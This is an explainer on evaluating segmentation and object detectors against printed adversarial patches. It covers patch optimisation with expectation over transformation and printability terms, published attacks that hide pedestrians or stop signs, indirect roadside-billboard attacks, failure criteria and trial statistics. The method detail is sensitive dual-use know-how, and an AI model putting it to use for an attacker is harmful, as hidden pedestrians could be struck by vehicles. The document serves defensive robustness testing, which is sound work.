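# Security evaluation of segmentation and detection models under physical patch attacks

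## Segmentation, detection and the printed patch

An adversarial patch is a localised printed pattern that makes a computer vision model fail when it appears in a camera's view. An attacker finds the pattern by numerical optimisation, prints it on paper, card or cloth and places it in the scene, without any access to the camera or its software. The first patches worked against image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Cars, robots and surveillance systems depend more on semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel, and on object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. A patch can make these models miss an object, detect one that is not there, or mislabel one that is. A security evaluation measures how often such failures occur, and whether the pattern causes them or they would occur with any piece of card in the same place.

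### What the two kinds of model output

Take a photograph through a car's windscreen: a road, two parked cars, a pedestrian at the kerb and a stop sign.

A segmentation model gives every pixel a score for each class on a fixed list. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues write this output as an array of height by width by number of classes. The final label map keeps the highest-scoring class at each pixel. Their test photographs, from the Cityscapes collection of urban driving scenes, measure 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so the model labels about 2.1 million pixels per image. A pedestrian appears in the label map as a person-shaped region, but two pedestrians walking close together would appear as one region because the model doesn't distinguish between individuals of the same class.

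A detector returns a short list of boxes, perhaps four here, each with a position, a class and a score. YOLO v2, a frequent target in patch research, selects its boxes from 1,805 candidates. It divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each, as Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues explain in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). Each candidate has four coordinates, a confidence that it contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software multiplies the confidence by the highest class probability and discards the box if the product is below a threshold (0.1 in the paper's experiments). Non-maximum suppression then removes boxes that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one.

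Those 1,805 candidates are why detection is grouped with segmentation as dense prediction. The similarity is even clearer in the detector FCOS. As *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) describes it, each location on FCOS's internal feature map predicts class scores and the distances to the four sides of a box. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify them. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) treats all of these as one problem, classifying many targets in a single image, where the target is a pixel in segmentation and a proposed box in detection.

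To hide a pedestrian, a patch must suppress every candidate box that covers the pedestrian, because one remaining box is enough for a detection. Eykholt and colleagues therefore minimised the highest stop-sign probability across all boxes in all cells. When Xie and colleagues altered an image to attack Faster R-CNN, the network proposed new boxes and could classify those correctly. They overcame this by attacking about 3,000 proposals per image instead of about 300.

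### Scoring the output

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a prediction matches the truth. It is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right. They share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a correct detection at the common threshold of 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.75 the prediction counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian as missed.

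For segmentation, the same ratio applies to the pixels of one class, and mean IoU (mIoU) is its average over all classes. If the IoU is 0.95 for road, 0.85 for car and 0.60 for person, the mIoU is 0.80. A patch that reduces the person IoU to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged lowers the mIoU to 0.60. With 19 classes, the same loss would lower the mIoU by only about 0.03.

Some evaluators average over images instead, and the order of operations then makes a large difference. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports two versions of its score for how accurately a defence locates a patch. Suppose one image has an overlap of 9,000 pixels out of a union of 10,000, and another has 20 out of 100. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.55. Pooling the pixels first gives 9,020 out of 10,100, or 0.89, because nearly all the pixels come from the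 first image.

Detectors need further measures, because they can both miss objects and invent them. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Take a busier street with four pedestrians, where the detector reports five boxes. The table goes down the list from the highest score:

| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
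|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Each row corresponds to a different score threshold. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues define average precision (AP) in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) as the area under the curve traced by these precision and recall pairs. Each correct box adds a quarter to recall at the precision of its row, so the AP is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the curve. The mean AP over classes is called mAP.

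If a patch lowers the first pedestrian's score from 0.95 to 0.25, the box drops to the bottom of the list and AP falls to 0.57. A car that acts only on boxes scoring above 0.5 will then not react to that pedestrian, even though the drop in AP looks moderate.

### How a patch differs from faint noise

Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns faint changes to the whole image rather than patches. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε. In one example from Xie and colleagues, every colour channel changes by less than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Such changes reduced one segmentation network's score from 65.5% mIoU to 4.1%, and that of one version of Faster R-CNN from 69.1% mAP to 5.9%. When the researchers shuffled the same perturbations at random, the scores returned almost to normal (65.5% and 68.7%), which shows that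 the damage came from the arrangement of the noise rather than its amount.

An attacker in the street cannot add noise to the whole image a camera captures. *DPatch* (2018), an early patch attack on detectors, rejected whole-image noise as impractical against web cameras and autonomous vehicles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, gave three reasons: a camera may fail to register such small changes, a printer reproduces colours imperfectly, and an attacker cannot alter the background behind a road sign.

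A patch reverses the constraint. It occupies a limited area, and inside that area the pixels may take any value. With a mask $\mu$ that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\mu)\odot x + \mu\odot\delta$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ holds the patch in its place and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In Pintor, Angioni and colleagues' *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a set of ready-made patches for testing classifiers, each patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, about 5% of the area. A defence that assumes small changes to pixel values has no purchase on a patch of this kind.

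### How an attacker optimises a patch

The attacker starts with a patch of random pixels, pastes it into a batch of photographs and runs the target model. A loss function turns the output into a single number that falls as the model comes closer to the desired failure. Backpropagation, normally used to train a network's weights, then shows how to change each pixel of the patch to lower this number, while the weights stay fixed. Pintor and colleagues ran 5,000 such passes over 20 training images.

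A patch made for one exact position would stop working as soon as the camera moved. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced, deals with this by optimising the average result over many random views. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used it in this form:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

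Here $A$ pastes patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as rotation or resizing, and $\hat{y}$ is the attacker's target label. Averaging over images as well makes the patch universal, meaning it does not depend on one background.

Nesti and colleagues compared patches made with and without EOT. Those made without it did more harm when pasted into Cityscapes photographs, but had no adversarial effect on billboards in a simulated 3D town. The EOT patches kept some effect in the simulator and outdoors. An evaluator who tests only by pasting patches into photographs could therefore rank the two kinds in the wrong order.

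Two more terms prepare the pattern for the printer. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, minimised

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The printability term $L_{nps}$ adds up the distance from each patch pixel to the nearest colour in a set that a printer can reproduce. The smoothness term $L_{tv}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is zero for a plain grey square and very high for a checkerboard of single black and white pixels. Printing and photographing the patch tends to blur out such fine detail. The attack term $L_{obj}$ is the highest object confidence left in the image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

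All this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients through them. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or build a patch on other models and hope that it transfers. Brown and colleagues optimised one patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. To succeed reliably, the patch had to be much larger than those needed for simpler white-box attacks on a single image. How well a patch transfers also depends on what counts as success. The patches of Pintor and colleagues still lowered the accuracy of classifiers with adversarial training (training on attacked images), but almost never produced the label the attacker had chosen. Zheng and colleagues use white-box patches for their benchmark because they want to test the worst case. A weak black-box result is little evidence of how well an attack would work for someone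 who obtains the model.

### From stickers to hidden pedestrians

Brown and colleagues produced the best-known demonstration of a universal patch. Their classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the patch, printed as a sticker, beside the banana, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, they pasted a picture of a real toaster into test images, which was much less effective than the optimised patch.

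In their 2017 study, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier misclassified it as a different sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied the same year in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the images and videos of the altered signs, and both detectors found them about as well as ordinary ones. They pointed out that the classifier had received close crops of the sign, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removed most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector has to find the sign first, and the position of its bounding boxes varies. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown detectors to be vulnerable, not that they were immune.

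That position lasted less than a year. *ShapeShifter* (2018) presented conspicuous stop-sign patterns that defeated Faster R-CNN. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) varied position, size and perspective during optimisation so that one pattern would work across many grid cells. YOLO v2 missed a stop sign covered by their printed poster in 85.6% of indoor frames and 72.5% of outdoor frames. Against Faster R-CNN, for which they had not optimised it, the poster worked in 85.9% of indoor frames but only 40.2% of outdoor frames. They also reported first results with stickers that made the detector report a stop sign where there was none.

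*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questioned whether this was a serious threat. It argued that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The objection is fair for stop signs, and it also applies to measurement, because a patch deserves attention only for the harm it does beyond covering part of the object.

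Thys and colleagues made that comparison for people, who vary far more in appearance than signs do. Their patch, about 40 centimetres square, hides a person who holds it in front of the body. They pasted patches into test photographs and measured recall, which was 100% without a patch, 87.1% with a square of random noise and 26.5% with the best patch. The baseline is 100% because the reference boxes came from the same detector, so people it missed from the start were not counted. The noise square is a control patch, a harmless patch of the same size and in the same position. Covering part of the body therefore lowered recall by about 13 points, and the optimised pattern lowered it by a further 61. Later evaluations apply the same idea image by image, in the conditional attack success rate. The printed patch also worked on video, though Thys and colleagues give no rate for it and note that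 the holder has to keep it in the right place.

Detectors are still vulnerable to patch attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 undefended detectors against white-box hiding patches and measured an average AP for persons of 30.7%, with a range from 4.6% to 65.1%. The evidence for physical attacks on segmentation models is weaker. Nesti and colleagues printed a patch on a billboard and found it so much less effective outdoors than in digital tests that they questioned its practical relevance.

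### What "multi-modal" covers

These results all concern a camera and one model. Many systems combine the camera with LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar (which uses radio waves) or an infrared camera. Others combine vision with language or action. A grounding vision-language model takes an image and a phrase, such as "the man beside the red car", and locates the object described. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements.

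Ink changes the colour of a surface but hardly changes its shape. A pedestrian behind a patterned card still reflects laser pulses, so a hiding attack may fail if the system keeps every object that LiDAR alone supports. It may succeed if the system requires the camera to confirm the object, or if a network that merges both signals has learned to rely mostly on the camera. A second sensor may offer little protection against altering attacks, because LiDAR can confirm that a flat plate stands on a pole, but the system reads the words on the plate mainly through the camera. In thermal infrared, a patch's effect depends largely on its material, since a card that blocks body heat can change the image whatever its pattern.

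When a model takes language prompts, the attacker usually does not know what the user will ask, so a patch has to work across many phrasings. An error about an object that nobody mentions may have no consequence. A robot takes new images as it moves, so a single bad frame may do no harm. But if its arm has already reached towards the wrong place, its next step starts from there.

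## Deciding what to test and what counts as failure

Whether a detector passes a patch test depends partly on who the attacker is assumed to be, where the patch goes and which errors count as failures. A car's detector may cope with a pattern on a pedestrian's jacket but fail when a larger one fills the billboard behind her. An assessor records these choices before the first trial, because anyone who makes them afterwards can pick the ones that give the preferred result.

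### The attacker's goal, position and resources

A hiding attack makes an object disappear from the output, a creating attack adds a false one, and an altering attack changes an object's label. These goals differ in difficulty. Creating a false pedestrian takes only one box above the score threshold, whereas hiding a real one means suppressing every box that covers the person. An altering attack has to keep the box and change its class, which is harder still if the attacker needs a particular class, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign. A patch made for one goal will usually look weak when scored on another.

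The position of the patch determines whether the attacker needs the target's cooperation. Someone avoiding a surveillance camera can wear the patch, but a pedestrian would not willingly hide from an oncoming car, so an attacker who wants to cause that accident has to put the patch on something else, such as a bus shelter or a parked van. Position also affects how to interpret the result. If the patch is on the object, the assessor needs a control patch to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the object. A patch beside the object does not cover it, but works only if the model's output for the object depends on its surroundings.

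The assessor should record patch size in centimetres as well as pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a patch 40 cm wide spans 80 pixels at 10 metres and 20 pixels at 40 metres. A test that pastes an 80-pixel patch onto a distant pedestrian therefore simulates a much larger patch than the attacker would carry. Using several patches, such as one on the front of a coat and one on the back, adds area and covers more viewing angles. If four patches do more harm than one, the extra area may be the whole reason, so the assessor should also compare them at equal total area.

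White-box access normally gives the attacker the best chance. The result of a black-box attack depends on how many queries the test allows and what each query returns. An attacker who sees the detector's scores can tell when a small change to the patch helps a little, but one who sees only the final boxes learns nothing until a box disappears. Someone who buys the same camera can query it thousands of times unobserved, while an online service may limit or log the requests. Because "black-box" covers all of these cases, the record needs to include the number of queries and the kind of output. It also needs to include whether the attacker knows about any defence, because an adaptive attack may defeat a defence that stops ordinary patches.

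A usable record of the attack can be short. For example, the attacker tries to hide a pedestrian from the model with one printed patch of at most 3 by 2 metres, placed on a roadside surface at least a metre from the pedestrian. The attacker has full knowledge of the model but no access to the camera or its software.

### When the patch lies away from the object

That record describes an indirect attack, in which the patch and the mislabelled pixels are in different places. Nakka and Salzmann (2019) studied how far such an effect can reach in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. They made small digital changes to pixel values rather than printing patches, so their results show how sensitive the models are, not what an attacker could achieve in a street.

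They used two masks. The perturbation mask $M$ equals 1 where the attacker may change pixels, and the fooling mask $F$ equals 1 where the attacker wants wrong labels. In an indirect attack the two don't overlap, so $M \odot F = 0$. The attacker then looks for the perturbation

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \sum_{j:F_j=1} J\big(y_j^{t}, f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big) + \sum_{j:F_j=0} J\big(y_j^{pred}, f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big)$$

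where $X$ is the image, $f(\cdot)_j$ is the model's prediction at pixel $j$, and $J$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the prediction matches the label beside it. The first sum pulls the targeted pixels towards the attacker's label $y^t$. The second holds all other pixels to the labels $y^{pred}$ that the model gave before the attack. It worked well: more than 98% of the untargeted pixels kept their labels. An assessor who inspected only the area around the perturbation would have found nothing wrong.

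In the main experiment the targets were moving objects such as cars, and the attacker tried to relabel them as the nearest background class. The attacker could change only static parts of the scene, such as road and buildings, at a minimum distance from any moving object. The images measured 512 by 1,024 pixels. This table gives the share of targeted pixels that took the attacker's label:

| Network | No gap | 50 pixels away | 100 pixels away | 150 pixels away |
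|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

The attack stopped once it reached 90%, so the figures of 90% are a ceiling and hide any differences between the three networks.

A network's sensitivity to indirect attacks depends on how much of the image it uses to label each pixel. FCN, the oldest of the five, mainly uses nearby pixels. PSPNet pools information over large regions, and PSANet connects each position to all the others. This context helps them label ambiguous areas, but it also lets a disturbance in one part of the image affect labels elsewhere. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks. Their results better fit the narrower claim that networks using more context are more sensitive, because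 DRN was more sensitive than FCN despite being slightly less accurate on clean images (0.64 mIoU against 0.66).

The distance experiment overstates what a single patch could do, since the attacker could alter every static pixel beyond the gap. Two further experiments restricted the area. In one, an optimisation step chose the most sensitive blocks of background in each image and left about 5% of the static pixels open to change. The attack still relabelled 44% of the targeted pixels for PSANet and 21% for PSPNet, but only 1% for FCN. (The results for a second dataset, PASCAL VOC, repeat the Cityscapes figures to the last digit. This looks like a copying error, so they add no evidence.)

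The other experiment comes closest to a printed patch. It placed one fixed pattern in the centre of every image and counted how many pixels anywhere in the image changed label. A pattern covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of the labels for PSANet, 11% for PSPNet and 4% for FCN. A pattern covering 9% changed 90%, 83% and 18%. These counts include the pixels under the pattern, which could account for half of FCN's 18%. A billboard of 3 by 2 metres fills 2.3% of a 1,024 by 2,048 image from about 22 metres away, given a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

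It is unclear whether a real billboard would have this effect, since Nesti and colleagues' printed one had little effect outdoors. The scope should still include patch position, because the ranking of models depends on it. An assessor who allowed patches only on the object would miss the large difference between PSANet and FCN when patches are at a distance, and might recommend PSANet for its higher accuracy.

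### Turning a hazard into a failure condition

The next decision is which errors count. Vision researchers usually report a rate per frame or per image, but accidents depend on what happens over time. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress that an attack on one component does not guarantee harm to the vehicle. Conversely, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that some weaknesses rarely show up in static tests of perception alone, because the modules are so closely connected.

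A failure condition starts from the hazard and works back to something that the assessor can observe in the model's output. Suppose the hazard is that a car hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops within

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 21 \text{ metres.}$$

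A tracker is software between the detector and the brakes that links detections from frame to frame and keeps an object in memory when the detector briefly misses it. Suppose the camera takes ten frames per second and the tracker drops an object at the sixth missed frame in a row. One or two misses then do no harm, but six last 0.6 seconds, during which the car travels 8.3 metres. If the misses begin when the pedestrian is 29 metres away, the tracker drops the pedestrian at about 21 metres, just when the car has to start braking.

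The detector fails if it misses a pedestrian in the car's path for six or more frames in a row, beginning anywhere within 30 metres. A script can check this condition, so each approach to the pedestrian has a yes-or-no result. The assessor then repeats each approach with a control patch in the same place.

The per-frame miss rate can't replace a failure condition based on how long the tracker loses a pedestrian. Two 30-frame recordings with 15 misses each both have a miss rate of 50%. If the misses alternate with detections, the tracker never loses the pedestrian, but if they are consecutive, it loses her for a full second.

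High miss rates make long gaps in detection likely. If misses were independent, the probability of missing all of any given six frames would be 0.9⁶, or 53%, at a miss rate of 90% per frame, but only 1.6% at a rate of 50%. Zhang and colleagues rate attacks for continuity, or how steadily they work, and give at most a medium rating to an attack that succeeds less than 90% of the time. A medium rating is enough to corrupt the tracker, which can then carry the error through frames where the attack fails, but directly misleading the prediction of other road users' movements requires the highest rating. To cause a collision or sudden braking, the error must also be close to the vehicle. These rules are deliberately coarse and helped experts sort published attacks by hand, so the assessor should replace the 90% with the actual limits of the tracker under test.

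The same error rate can be serious in one system and harmless in another. If a patch hides a person in 95% of frames, a car could easily miss that person for six frames in a row. An intruder alarm that reacts to any detection would probably still go off, since a person who crosses its view for 100 frames would be detected in about five of them. The alarm fails only if it never detects the person during the crossing.

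The failure criterion for attacks that create false objects also needs a minimum duration. A false pedestrian counts as a failure if it appears in the car's lane, close enough to trigger braking, for as many frames as the tracker needs to accept a new object. For a segmentation model that marks where a delivery robot may drive, failure could mean labelling more than a tenth of the kerb in the robot's planned path as drivable ground. This threshold needs a justification, such as the width of a wheel.

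### How many trials

Suppose the assessor runs 30 approaches, each in a new scene with a separately optimised patch, and the pedestrian never disappears. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If the true rate is $p$, a single trial passes without failure with probability $1-p$, and 30 independent trials all do so with probability $(1-p)^{30}$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

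$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

Thirty trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 9.5%. For $n$ such trials, the upper bound is approximately $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. It takes 59 such trials to bring the bound below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%.

A single failure raises the upper confidence bound considerably. With one failure in 30 trials, the observed rate is 3.3%, but the upper bound is 14.9%. If the assessor has set a limit of 5%, this detector hasn't passed, but it hasn't clearly failed either, because the lower bound is only 0.2%. Such cases need a third verdict, inconclusive, and a larger test to resolve them.

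The pass criterion has to state how many failures it tolerates. All three rules in this table ensure that a detector with a true failure rate of 5% or more passes at most 5% of the time:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

A rule that allows no failures requires the fewest trials, but it rejects nearly half of the detectors whose failure rate is one-fifth of the limit. The assessor has to choose the number of trials and allowed failures before testing, because someone who plans 59 trials, sees a failure and then continues to 93 gives a bad detector two chances to pass.

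The limit applies to trials in which a patch is present. For ordinary faults, an engineer can multiply a failure rate by how often the situation occurs, but this doesn't work well for patches because the attacker decides how often that is and can choose the spot where a failure does the most harm.

### Frames and images that share a patch

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but patch tests easily violate that. Consecutive frames of a video show the same pedestrian in the same light, from almost the same angle. If the detector finds her in one frame, it will probably find her in the next.

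Suppose a test consists of ten videos of 300 frames each, and the detector never misses the pedestrian. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1% if all 3,000 frames are treated as independent, but $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or 26%, if each video counts as one trial. The second figure is the appropriate one for claims about new streets and new pedestrians.

When some frames fail, the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, measures how much information is lost because frames from the same video are correlated. Here $m$ is the number of frames per video, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those frames, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 300 frames per video and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is about 150, so 3,000 frames from ten videos carry as much information as 20 independent frames. Filming at a higher frame rate would add hardly any information.

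Sharing a patch across images has a similar effect. In the experiment with a fixed central pattern, Nakka and Salzmann optimised the pattern on 100 images and evaluated it on 400 others. The results on those 400 images give a precise estimate of that pattern's effect, but little information about another pattern that the same optimisation might produce from a different random start.

Suppose five patches, each tested in the same 40 scenes, cause 24, 4, 2, 2 and 0 failures. Then 32 of 200 trials fail, a rate of 16%. If the trials were independent, the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate would be about 20%. But most of the failures come from one patch, and a sixth patch could resemble either the best or the worst of the five.

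Bootstrap resampling takes this into account. The assessor arranges the results in a grid with a row for each scene and a column for each patch. A program then draws 40 rows and five columns at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the failure rate where they cross, weighting each result by how often it was drawn. After about 10,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of these failure rates is the upper bound. If each trial is a video, its frames stay together. In this example, resampling the columns alone already raises the bound from 20% to about 37%.

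The method can't give a useful bound if no trial failed, because every resample also gives zero. The assessor then has to return to the formula for clean runs, with the number of independent scenes or patches as $n$. With only five patches, about a third of the resamples leave out the worst one, so the bound is rough, and adding five patches would improve it far more than adding 40 scenes.

For a security test, the average over patches may also be the wrong measure. An attacker who has made five patches will use the one that causes failures in 24 of 40 scenes, so the relevant failure rate is closer to 60% than to the 16% average. Choosing the worst patch and reporting its rate on the same scenes slightly overstates that rate, because the patch may have ranked worst partly by luck. Choosing the patch on one set of scenes and measuring its failure rate on another avoids this. The resulting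 bound covers only patches made by the same attack method, and a better method could exceed it.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The article sets no metric or threshold for these measures. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed, choose their own accuracy metrics but must declare the metrics and accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*,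 Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and want their analysis to inform the standards that are meant to supply the missing detail.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, which were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The stated reasons include delayed technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

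Cars are regulated separately through type approval, the official certification of a vehicle model before sale. The type-approval laws are listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a few articles of the amended Act apply to products in that section. Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The European Commission's *Article 109* page shows this wording for the regulation on vehicle safety, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* shows it for the regulation on type approval. The European Parliament and Council expect the vehicle laws to include corresponding requirements "in due course". Neither the Act nor the vehicle laws currently specify how many patch trials a pedestrian detector must pass.

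The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, which affects many industrial robots. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Another new provision covers high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. Systems that meet that law's conditions count as satisfying the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but the provision does not prescribe any test with adversarial examples.

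The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The scope record above fits easily into this scheme, because a printed patch is an evasion attack, which the taxonomy lists under integrity violations, and black-box evasion has its own entry. Using these terms makes results easier to compare. The document is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends too much on the application.

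None of these texts sets a metric or a threshold for patch attacks, so the assessor has to choose a limit, such as 5%, and justify it in the report based on the hazard. A provider could also comply on paper by declaring a metric that hides the problem. For example, a model's mIoU over many classes hardly changes when a patch makes every pedestrian disappear.

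## Making the test attack strong enough

When a patch fails to hide a pedestrian, the detector may be robust, or the optimisation that produced the patch may have stopped too early. The test result looks the same in both cases, and more trials don't distinguish them, because 299 trials without a failure using a poor patch only put an upper bound on the failure rate for poor patches. The assessor therefore has to show that the attack was about as strong as the scope allows.

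*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, lists checks for whether the test attack is strong enough. Each check would have exposed a flaw in evaluations of defences that later failed. The guide warns against following the list mechanically, and some of the checks need adjusting for patches.

### Checking the optimisation

An attack has converged when further steps no longer improve it. The guide recommends plotting success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the number of steps to confirm. *SegPGD* (2022) attacked a PSPNet segmentation network that other researchers had adversarially trained, and the network's mIoU was 19.0% after 20 steps, 14.2% after 40 and 10.8% after 100. Stopping at 20 steps would have given an mIoU three-quarters higher than running all 100, and mIoU may still have been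 falling at that point.

EOT uses different random views at every step, so the loss fluctuates. Scoring the patch every few hundred steps on a fixed set of images and views gives a readable curve. The assessor should also score it on held-out images. If success keeps rising on the fixed set but falls on the held-out images, the patch has overfitted, and adding training images will help more than running more steps.

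Larger patches should do more damage because they give the optimiser more pixels. If a patch that covers a whole pedestrian doesn't hide her, the test software probably has a bug. A plain card of that size would hide her too, so the assessor needs to plot damage against patch size for both the optimised patch and a control patch. *OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) enlarged a patch from 1.9% to 7.6% of the image, and the mIoU of one segmentation network fell from 73% to 60%. The paper gives results for a random patch only at the smallest size, so part of the additional fall may come from covering more of the scene.

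A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transferred patch, because an attacker who knows the model could use the transferred one. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a white-box patch that did worse. A patch optimised on the detectors YOLOv5 and SSD reduced YOLOv5's mAP to 33.1%, while a patch optimised on Faster R-CNN and SSD, without YOLOv5, reduced it to 28.2%. The first patch was therefore at least 4.9 percentage points weaker than the best possible attack on YOLOv5.

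One cause of such a result is gradient masking, where part of the system gives the optimiser no useful direction. Suppose the software rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before detection. A tiny change to the patch then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero even where a larger change would hide the pedestrian. The tester can often get around this by ignoring the rounding when computing gradients and keeping it when computing the output. Another check is to run a search that uses only the model's outputs and needs no gradients. If this search succeeds where the gradient-based attack failed, the gradient-based attack needs to be fixed.

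The optimised patch also has to do more harm than a random one, but the margin depends on the control patch. On the COCO photographs that Zhu and colleagues used, YOLOv5 had an mAP of 60.1% with random noise patches, 58.9% with grey ones and 53.8% with white ones. The same attack would look about six points stronger compared with noise than with white, so the safest comparison is the most harmful plain patch.

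### Several losses and several starts

A loss function can also direct the optimiser towards the wrong pixels. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for segmentation, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. If the network already mislabels a pixel and gives the true class a probability of 1%, reducing that probability to 0.01% raises the loss by 4.6 without changing the label. Reducing the probability from 60% to 40% for a correctly labelled pixel may change its label, but raises the loss by only 0.4. Some attacks therefore leave pixels that are already mislabelled out of the loss.

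Detectors have a similar problem. Suppose 20 boxes cover a pedestrian, each with a score of 0.9. A patch that lowers 19 of them to 0.1 brings the average down to 0.14, but the detector still finds her with the remaining box. Minimising the highest score avoids this, but each step then uses only one box's score. Since neither loss is always better, the assessor should try both.

*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) combines attacks with different losses for this reason. It includes no black-box attack, on the grounds that adversarial training rarely causes gradient masking. That argument doesn't apply to defences that filter the image before it reaches the network.

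Random starting points also matter, and the 2019 guide mentions using at least ten as effective. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from optimising against YOLOv5 with four random seeds. If one start in ten gives a much better patch, the assessor should report that patch and run more starts, because an attacker can do the same.

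### How robust segmentation models lost their robustness

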